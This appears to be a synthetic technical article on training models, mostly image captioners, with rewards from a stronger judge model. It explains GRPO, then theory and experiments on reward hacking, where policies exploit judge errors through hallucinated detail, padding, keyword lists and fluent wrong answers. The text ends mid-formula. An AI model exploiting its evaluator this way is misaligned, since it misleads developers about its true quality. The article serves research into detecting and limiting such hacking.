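# Using a stronger model's judgements as the reward for training a weaker one

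## How a stronger model's judgement becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics or programming, the procedure can be a short script that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. This is called a verifiable reward. No script can judge the quality of photograph descriptions, stories, advice or most explanations. Such open-ended work makes up 56% of real use of language models, according to a figure cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

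A common way around the problem is to have a second model, usually a stronger one, read the output and supply the number. The model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, a policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible responses to a given prompt (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The second model is called the judge, whether it writes out an assessment or only returns a number. This arrangement is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

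### The training loop

Suppose the policy is a small captioner, a model that describes images. Given a photograph, it writes four different captions, because it picks its words partly at random. The judge takes the photograph together with each caption and returns a score out of ten. A training algorithm then shifts the captioner's weights slightly, so that captions scoring above the group's average become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable. The loop repeats with the next photograph. The captioner never sees an example caption and learns only from the scores. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a loop like this to train a three-billion-parameter captioner on about 75,000 images, though it scored the captions less directly than with a mark out of ten.

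Their algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If the judge gives the $G$ outputs for one prompt the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

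$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage raises the output's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push.

If four captions score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the deviations are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The squared deviations average 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.41. Dividing each deviation by it gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gets ±1.22 instead of ±1.41, but the order stays the same. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives its caption's advantage, so good and bad phrases in the same caption are rewarded equally.

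Suppose the caption that the judge scored 8 is fluent but mentions a cat that isn't in the photograph. The table compares the judge's scores with those of an imaginary careful checker, who gives the same caption a 3.

| Caption | Judge's score | Advantage in training | Careful checker's score | Advantage under the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red mug stands beside an open laptop while a grey cat sleeps on the chair. | 8 | +1.41 | 3 | −1.35 |
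| A red mug and an open laptop on a wooden table. | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.96 |
| An open laptop on a table, with a mug to its right. | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.96 |
| A table with some things on it. | 4 | −1.41 | 4 | −0.58 |

Only the judge's scores enter the training, so the words about the cat get the same upward push as the words about the mug, and the two accurate captions get none. Since the captioner uses the same weights for every image, the update probably also makes it more likely to add a plausible occupant to other domestic scenes. A single mistaken 8 hardly matters over thousands of photographs, but a judge that regularly gives a point or two for confident detail it has failed to check pushes the captioner the same way on image after image.

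Dividing by the standard deviation can give a faint preference of the judge as much weight as a strong one. For example, scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce the same four advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias towards prompts where the scores barely vary, and reports a proposal to leave the division out. The drawback of leaving it out is that hard questions where only a few attempts succeed get less weight. If all four captions score the same, the model learns nothing from the group.

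The judge's score is a proxy reward: it stands in for what the developer wants, which here is an accurate and informative caption. To check whether a higher score reflects better captions, the developer needs a reference evaluation, a separate measure of quality that is not used in training. It can come from human raters, a known answer, or a more capable judge. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors while true quality stalls or falls. The arithmetic above is enough to produce this without any intent on the policy's part.

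Motwani and colleagues found this gap in a training run on short fiction with a fixed list of criteria. The reward climbed steadily until it was close to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the untrained model's, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, fluctuated and levelled off within a few hundred steps. In captioning, the common symptom is captions of the wrong length. Xing and colleagues report that judges biased towards long or short outputs produce captioners that pad their captions or cut them short, and *CapRL++* (2026), which covers video as well as still images, describes the same weakness.

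Most recipes include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the outputs similar to those the judge was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. How much the penalty helps is unclear. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, saw no gain from it and left it out.

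### Forms a judgement can take

GRPO needs one number per output, which can come from any source. The simplest source is a direct score. Liu, Yu and colleagues had their judges score each response with a whole number from 0 to 9, then made the scale finer by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that puts 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields a reward of 7.4. The finer scale is useful because ties within a group provide no training signal.

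A judge can also choose the better of two outputs, which avoids having to decide what a score of 7 means. Motwani and colleagues have the judge compare every output in the group with every other. Each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so a caption that beats two of the other three gets 0.67. This takes much more computation as the group grows. Four captions need six comparisons, while a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, needs 2,016.

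The usual way to avoid that expense is to collect the choices beforehand and train a reward model on them, that is, a judge whose only job is to return a score. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two outputs predicts which one wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, its predicted chance of winning is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. GRPO would remove such a shift anyway, because it subtracts the group's mean.

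A rubric breaks the verdict into separate criteria. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, split a detailed human-written caption into small checkable claims and have a model mark each one as supported, contradicted or missing in the captioner's text. Supported claims add to the reward and contradicted ones subtract from it, with a visual detail counting twice as much as an object's presence. Missing claims don't affect the reward, so that the captioner has no reason to guess. But if the human caption never mentions the chair, nothing in it contradicts the imaginary cat on the chair, and the invention may well go unpenalized.

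The judgement can also come from questions. Xing and colleagues give the caption, without the image, to a small text-only model and have it answer multiple-choice questions about the picture. The reward is the share of correct answers. For a question about the colour of a mug, a caption that includes "red mug" earns the point. They class this as a verifiable reward because the last step only matches an answer against a key, but a stronger model wrote that key. The captioner has three billion parameters, and the questions and answers used to train it came from a vision model with 72 billion. A caption that mentions a cat that isn't there could again go unpunished, because questions drawn from the photograph's real contents would seldom touch on it. Rubrics and questions ensure that certain facts get checked but mostly miss errors elsewhere, whereas a judge that gives a direct score could notice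 any error but might not.

### Why a stronger judge might help

The main reason to hope this works is that judging an output is often easier than producing it. A model writing a good caption has to find and name everything of note in the picture, but a judge can reject the sentence about the cat just by looking for a cat. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the term covers several phenomena. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, just as a person may fail to remember a name but still pick it from a list. Checking a solution to a computational problem is also often easier than finding one, but the reason lies in the structure of the problem and has little to do with memory.

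Motwani and colleagues measured the gap for short fiction. They had a model write several stories for one prompt, compare them in pairs and pick its favourite. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether the favourites were better than stories the same model had written in a single attempt. With two or more candidates, the favourites won more than half the time. Their advantage grew with the number of candidates, and at every number it was larger for a model of eight billion parameters than for one of four billion. So, by GPT-5.2's judgement, the models could recognise better stories than they typically wrote. However, a taste that GPT-5.2 shared with the model it was judging would produce the same result as a real gap.

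A model judge can also keep up with the volume of answers that reinforcement learning produces, because it runs on the same kind of hardware as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for each of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the questions produces about nine million answers to score. People can't keep up with reinforcement learning at this scale. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 65,000 human comparisons for their whole project.

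"Stronger" often means larger. Motwani and colleagues note that projects with rubric rewards tend to use a separate, larger model as the judge. Their own method instead uses a frozen copy of the policy and relies on the gap alone. Size matters mainly as a sign of skill at the task, on the assumption that a model that can describe the kitchen accurately will also notice errors in another model's description.

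Training can make a model a better judge without making it larger. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on a larger model's verdicts, the judges' agreement with that model rose markedly. Letting untrained judges reason before they answered also helped, except at the smallest size.

A judge can also be stronger because it has the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models grade one policy's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. They measured the grades' agreement with a rule-based check on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the correct answer, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with it. Having the answer more than made up for a nearly 400-fold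 difference in size, and it raised DeepSeek-V3's own score to 0.98.

That result weakens the case that judging is easy. Without an answer key, checking a piece of mathematics can take much of the work of solving it. How far this applies to captions is less certain, because a photograph has many good descriptions and a reference caption is therefore a looser guide than a numerical answer. The figures also come from judges grading a fixed set of outputs, so they don't show how reliable the same judges would be during training, when the policy's outputs shift towards whatever the judge rewards.

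### Where the method came from

Image captioners were among the early language systems to be trained on a score. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues rewarded a captioner with CIDEr, a metric that measures how much a caption's words and phrases overlap with those in captions people wrote for the same image. The captioner produced one caption by random sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step, and training made the sampled caption more likely if it scored higher. This raised the best CIDEr score on the standard benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison, but uses the average score of a group of samples in place of the second caption's score.

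Optimizing a proxy was already causing problems in this work. At one stage, fragments such as "with a" accounted for most of the gains in the metric, even though that version of CIDEr included safeguards against gaming. The team fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so that unfinished sentences lost reward. Rewarding one of their simpler captioners with METEOR, another overlap metric, raised its METEOR score from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered its CIDEr score from 90.9 to 80.5.

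Learned judges came from research on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people could recognise but not demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Raters watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these picks and used its scores to train the policy. The backflip took about an hour of human time. Stiennon and colleagues applied the same method to summarising Reddit posts. Raters preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

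In both projects people still made the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model for part of that work and introduced the name RLAIF. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, showed a language model two responses to a provocative prompt, along with one of 16 written principles, and asked which response was less harmful. They trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these judgements and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The judge was no stronger than the policy, and was typically a plain pretrained model without the policy's further training. The team relied on written principles where later projects often rely on a larger judge. Too much training against the reward model led the assistant to pad its responses to most hostile prompts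 with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

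## Theory: why optimising a judge's score finds the judge's mistakes

Training shifts the policy's outputs towards whatever the judge rewards, so a judge that makes few mistakes at the start can make many later. A short calculation with the KL penalty shows how large this increase can be.

### How a rare mistake becomes the usual output

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Liu, Shi and Sun, gives the exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy assigns output $y$ the probability

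$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability, $r(y)$ is the judge's score and $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, divide the formula for one output by the formula for another, which removes $Z$:

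$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a captioner can write only two captions for a photograph, an accurate one and one that mentions a cat that isn't there. Before training, it writes the accurate caption 100 times as often, but the judge scores the false one 2 points higher.

| β | Boost to the flawed caption, relative to the accurate one | Odds of flawed to accurate | Share of captions with the cat |
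|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.01 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.07 to 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 times | 30 to 1 | 97% |

The overrated caption becomes more likely than the accurate one when β falls below about 0.43. Below that, rarity gives little protection. At β = 0.25, even a caption that starts a million times rarer than the accurate one becomes as likely if the judge overrates it by about 3.5 points. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the scale of the scores matters as much as β.

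A developer who tested this judge on the captioner's original output would see the cat about once in a hundred captions and conclude that the judge was 99% reliable. After training at β = 0.25, the same judge overrates 97% of the captions it scores. A judge's average accuracy therefore does not show whether it is safe to optimise. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in statistical terms that the error that matters is on the outputs that optimisation selects, which may be rare or absent in the data used to build and test the judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites work that also locates the harm among very high-scoring outputs that the starting model rarely produces.

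A stronger penalty also has a drawback. If two captions get the same score, the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the starting model, so an excellent kind of caption that the starting model hardly ever writes stays rare. He et al. therefore argue that only outputs with inflated scores need the penalty. That is true, but a developer who could reliably identify those outputs would already have a better judge.

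### Judges that accept or reject

Many judges return a plain yes or no. If every answer is either right or wrong, the accepted answers consist of right ones that the judge accepts and wrong ones that it accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, builds an account of reward hacking on this identity:

$$p = a\,T + (1-a)\,F$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $T$ is the true-positive rate (the share of right answers the judge accepts) and $F$ is the false-positive rate.

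Suppose the policy's accuracy is 0.2 and the judge's true-positive rate is 0.95. With a false-positive rate of 0.65, the pass rate is 0.19 + 0.52 = 0.71. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.9, the pass rate becomes 0.19 + 0.72 = 0.91. The training curve rises by 20 points, but the policy solves no more problems than before. The judge's approval also becomes much less informative, because the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 27% to 21%, barely above the 20% that would result from accepting everything.

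The false-positive rate can rise like this without any change in the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of wrong answers with fluent working and 50% of wrong answers with clumsy working. If a third of the policy's wrong answers are fluent, the overall rate is 0.65. If training raises the fluent share to eight ninths, the rate is 0.9. A false-positive rate measured before training therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, and it goes out of date as the policy changes.

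Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap between apparent and real success:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T) \le 1-a$$

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. It could reach 0.8 at an accuracy of 0.2 but only 0.1 at an accuracy of 0.9, so the same judge's score can be inflated more when the policy is weak or the task is hard. No experiment could contradict this form of the bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. An experiment could contradict the version that uses the accuracy measured before training. That version assumes that training doesn't make the policy worse. A policy that started at 0.8 and fell to 0.5 could show a gap of 0.5, well above the 0.2 limit implied by its starting accuracy.

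Zhou derives a tighter limit for a judge that has to commit to its own answer first. Such a judge works out the problem independently and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match exactly. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$F \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. A judge that solves 93% of those problems accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers, however persuasive they are. With a policy accuracy of 0.2, the gap can't exceed 0.8 × 0.07, or about 0.06.

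The conditions are hard to meet. The policy's answer must not influence the judge's, and there must be a definite answer to match, which rules out most captions and essays. $s$ must also be measured on problems the policy gets wrong. A judge might solve 93% of a test set but only 70% of those problems, particularly if the two models learned from similar data, and the ceiling would then be 30%. A judge that can't do the task gains little from committing to an answer first, and it will also reject many correct answers.

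Another defence is to use several judges. Zhou's argument against this assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal, an answer's plausibility, and that none becomes less likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises. It also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent among equally plausible answers. The chance that they all accept a wrong answer is then at least as high as it would be if their mistakes were fully independent.

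Suppose wrong answers are equally split between plausible and implausible ones, and three judges each accept 90% of the plausible ones and 30% of the implausible ones, deciding independently within each kind. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 60%. All three accept a given wrong answer 38% of the time, compared with 22% if their errors were fully independent. A majority vote accepts 59% of wrong answers, barely fewer than a single judge. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the share accepted rises to 73% when the vote must be unanimous and 97% under a majority vote. Such a shift can raise but never lower the false-positive rate under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns acceptance into rejection.

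So voting can't correct for a blind spot that the judges share. The proof assumes a shared blind spot and doesn't establish that real judges have one. A panel in which one member runs the code or looks up the object in the photograph may not fit this assumption. But in Zhou's measurements on arithmetic problems, judges from different model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

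In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any imperfect reward could be safe under all conditions. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Across all policies that choose their outputs partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. Ranking every policy correctly is a stricter requirement than ranking individual outputs correctly. Suppose a vague caption, a plain one and a rich one have true qualities of 4, 6 and 8, and the judge scores them 4, 5 and 8. The judge ranks the captions correctly, but a captioner that always writes the plain caption has a true quality of 6 and a score of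 5, while one that writes the vague caption 60% of the time and the rich one 40% of the time averages 5.6 on both. Switching from the first captioner to the second raises the score and lowers the quality. Such mixtures are ordinary because language models sample their outputs.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. But for a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is safe. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They suggest that a proxy can leave things out if, together, they matter no more than any one thing it includes.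 A rubric for captions would often fail that test, since the many small errors it omits can easily outweigh one item it lists.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any disagreement between proxy and true reward, however tiny, and includes policies that no training run would produce. It also counts harmless disagreements, where an excellent policy gets a low score and training never finds it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They conclude that safety has to come from limiting the optimisation or the available policies, because hardly any learned reward will be unhackable.

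*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more realistic definition of a good judge, which requires only that its scores correlate with true quality on the outputs of a starting policy. Reward hacking then means that training on this proxy leaves true quality lower than the starting policy's. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulation that rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. Among human drivers, who almost never block a motorway's entry ramps, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars did block the ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

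Their main theorem limits the damage. If ρ is the correlation between score and true quality under the starting policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{quality}}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta\,\text{score}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The Δ terms are the average changes since the start, and the σ terms are standard deviations among the starting policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. If the right-hand side is above zero, true quality must have improved. With a correlation of 0.8, the score has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations for each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ before the theorem guarantees an improvement.

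When a rare output becomes common, the chi-squared divergence grows much more than the KL divergence. In the caption example at β = 0.25, the flawed caption went from 1% of the output to 97%, which gives a KL divergence of about 4.3 and a chi-squared divergence of about 94. If the flawed caption had started a million times rarer than the accurate one and ended at the same 97%, the KL divergence would be about 13, only three times as much, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 936,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages making a very rare output common far more strongly than a KL penalty does. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with a related proof that chi-squared penalties provide guarantees that KL penalties can't.

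The theorem quickly becomes uninformative, however. Even with a correlation of 0.95, a chi-squared divergence of 94 means that the score must rise by three standard deviations before the theorem guarantees anything. A developer also needs true quality ratings for a sample of the starting outputs to estimate the correlation, and that sample may miss the rare outputs that matter most.

The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was also small in the language model experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true measure and a smaller one as the judge. The starting policy averaged 16.4 on the true measure. Training with no penalty lowered this to 9.2, a clear case of hacking. The KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the chi-squared penalty to 16.9, but the KL results varied by about 0.3 between runs. The choice of penalty therefore mattered far less than having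 one. Both penalty results come from the strength that worked best for each method, which a developer without the true measure would have to guess.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the judge's score into true quality plus an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Large errors become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but more slowly than that in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial losses.

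Consider a policy that behaves normally except that, with probability $1/t$, it produces an output that the judge overrates by at least $t$ points. Such outputs add at least 1 point to the average score, whatever $t$ is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for two kinds of error. In the heavy-tailed case, the starting policy's chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. In the other, the errors follow a standard normal distribution.

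| Size of error, $t$ | How often the new policy exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 |

Gaining a given amount of reward by exploiting larger mistakes takes more KL divergence from the starting model if the judge's errors are normally distributed, but less if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence. Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time, and its true quality is no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

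Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail when the errors depend on quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality and aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but its scores for middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, carry a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error as from an outstanding one. Optimising for higher scores therefore favours middling outputs that the judge overrates, and quality never rises above the middling range. The example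 is adapted from one that Kwa and colleagues give against their own hope that an assumption weaker than independence would be enough.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. A search for nonsense strings with high scores found nothing worth exploiting: using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

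A judge that gives marks out of ten can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its largest possible mistake is ten points. Optimising its score can still exploit smaller mistakes, as it did with the flawed caption, which needed only a 2-point advantage to dominate.

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a judge's accuracy, the share of output pairs it puts in the right order, from its reward variance, which measures how far apart its scores are for the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A judge might score every competent caption between 7.99 and 8.01, in the correct order, and give gibberish a 1. Its ranking would be perfect, but a captioner that never writes gibberish would get almost the same reward for every caption.

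Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible output, they show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate judge and fast with a very inaccurate one. They also show that which of two judges is better can depend on the policy, because a judge may give clearly different scores to one model's outputs but nearly identical scores to another's.

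To test this, they trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters against several judges, with a strong reward model standing in for true quality. They compressed one judge's scores into a narrow range but kept its ranking perfect, while another judge ordered only 66% of pairs correctly but had almost six times the reward variance. Training against the perfect ranker improved true quality significantly more slowly than training against the less accurate judges. In the first couple of passes through the data, training against a flawed judge even worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage faded with longer training, as true quality under the flawed judge levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

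The theory assumes exact gradients and raw rewards. GRPO rescales rewards, which should cancel any uniform shrinking of the scores, although Razin and colleagues report that the implications hold for GRPO too. Their comparison also covers only a handful of judges, one of which they built to demonstrate the effect. The result still complicates the choice of a judge, because a developer who wants fast progress will favour one that spreads its scores widely, and by the formula for the optimum, wide gaps between scores also make a rare flaw common when the judge rewards it.

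### Whether training reaches the errors

None of these results shows where a particular judge's errors are. The formula for the optimum requires the score of every possible output, and the worst errors may be on outputs nobody has looked at. The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, whereas a real run stops early and learns only from the outputs it samples. A flaw that occurs once in a million answers would appear about nine times in the nine million samples of a single pass at the scale of *DeepSeekMath*. In a run with 75,000 images and four captions each, it would most likely never appear, unless training on related outputs had made it more common.

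The path of a training run is also hard to predict. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under conditions it describes as very general, that stronger optimisation either moves true quality in only one direction or makes it change direction exactly once. A single change matches the rise and fall that experiments often show. But the conditions must exclude some judges. Suppose captions that score 6 are better than those that score 5, those that score 7 are worse, and those that score 8 are better again. Quality can then rise, fall and rise again as training moves the policy towards higher scores. A developer who sees quality start to fall therefore can't be sure from theory alone that it will keep falling.

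A developer can test the judge on the outputs the policy is currently producing. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the judge trained only on other models' outputs ordered 76% of pairs correctly when tested on such outputs, but only 59% when tested on the policy's own. Judges with this pattern worked poorly as training rewards and tended to cause reward hacking, although the usual benchmark score would have ranked them among the best.

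## Captioners trained on an overall score from another model

The simplest reward for a captioner is a single score for the whole caption. Researchers first took this score from models that measure how well a text matches an image, and later from models that read the caption and write a score. Both kinds of reward have led captioners to write more detailed captions, but most projects checked the improvement only with a model similar to the one that scored the captions in training.

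### Rewarding a match between image and text

OpenAI's CLIP consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image–text pairs, so that an image's embedding points in a direction closer to its own text than to other texts. The cosine of the angle θ between the two embeddings then measures how well a caption fits. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, rewarded a captioner with a rescaled version:

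$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos\theta,\ 0)$$

This score needs no human caption for comparison, so it can reward details that people left out. But CLIP learned by matching images with their own text among unrelated texts. To match an airport photograph, its text encoder has to register words such as "planes" and "terminal", but seldom their order. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that CLIP treats a caption much like a bag of words. A list of relevant nouns can therefore score as well as a sentence, and adding another noun at the end can raise the score further.

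Cho and colleagues first trained their captioner to imitate human captions from COCO, a standard collection of about 120,000 photographs, and then trained it further with different rewards. To test how specific the captions were, they used a CLIP model to search for the original photograph with each caption as the query.

| Reward after imitation | CLIP-S | Right photograph ranked first | CIDEr |
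|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 21.8% | 110.3 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 20.9% | 124.9 |
| CLIP-S | 0.860 | 42.5% | 11.2 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 0.793 | 35.8% | 71.0 |

When trained with CLIP-S as the only reward, the captioner beat human captions on the search test, where the human captions scored 29.5%, but it wrote badly. One airport caption ended "terminal window motion position area motionn". The fall in CIDEr somewhat overstates how much the captions worsened, because CIDEr also penalises true details that the human captions lack.

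The grammar reward came from a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder. Cho and colleagues trained it to tell human captions from copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled. The final reward was twice the CLIP score plus the network's estimated probability that the caption was grammatical. In a test on 50 photographs, people preferred the resulting captions to those of the CIDEr-trained captioner by 51% to 31%, and to those of the imitation-trained one by 49% to 42%. The test left out the captioner trained on CLIP-S alone, so it doesn't show how much the grammar reward contributed.

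Moratelli and colleagues replaced these invented mistakes with real ones. They trained captioners on two CLIP-based scores until the captions became garbled, retrained CLIP to reject those captions, and used the retrained model as the judge for a new captioner. Repeated words fell from 11.2 per caption under the original CLIP score to 2.6, compared with 1.5 before any reinforcement learning. CIDEr rose from 1.1 to 81.4, compared with 41.2 for a captioner whose judge was retrained only on artificially corrupted captions. This fits the theory that a judge needs to be accurate on the outputs that training selects, since the garbled captions were a sample of those outputs. But the team ran the process only once and had no people rate the results, so the new judge may have had weaknesses that word counts and CIDEr don't reveal.

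*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) has the best independent test in this early work. The reward was the log of the probability that CLIP assigned to the right image among 100 candidates. A caption that fits many of the candidates gets a low reward, however well it matches the target. The team then showed people ten similar-looking images and a caption, and asked which image the caption described. People chose correctly 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's text and 47.6% with the retrained one's. They chose correctly 42.8% of the time with the web captions that came with the images, although many of those were poor descriptions, such as "digital art selected for the #".

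People matched the captions to images, so a flaw that CLIP fails to detect but people notice couldn't have produced this gain. However, the test measures whether a caption identifies an image, and a false caption can do that too. One caption described a drawing as a bird with a pink nose. It wasn't a bird, but the pink nose led the participant to the right picture.

### VLRM: a larger captioner and a list of forbidden phrases

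*VLRM* (Dzabraev, Kunitsyn and Ivanyuta, 2024) applied the idea to BLIP-2, a captioner built on a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The captioner wrote one caption per image, using images from YouTube videos. The main judge was BLIP2-ITM, a component from an earlier stage of BLIP-2's training that estimates whether a text matches an image. The judge was therefore hardly stronger than the captioner, and the method relied on matching captions to images being easier than writing them.

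The full reward for the word or word-piece at position $k$ was

$$R_k = \text{match} + \text{fluency} - \text{no ending} - \sum_{s \ge k} \text{banned}_s - \sum_{s \ge k} \text{repeated}_s$$

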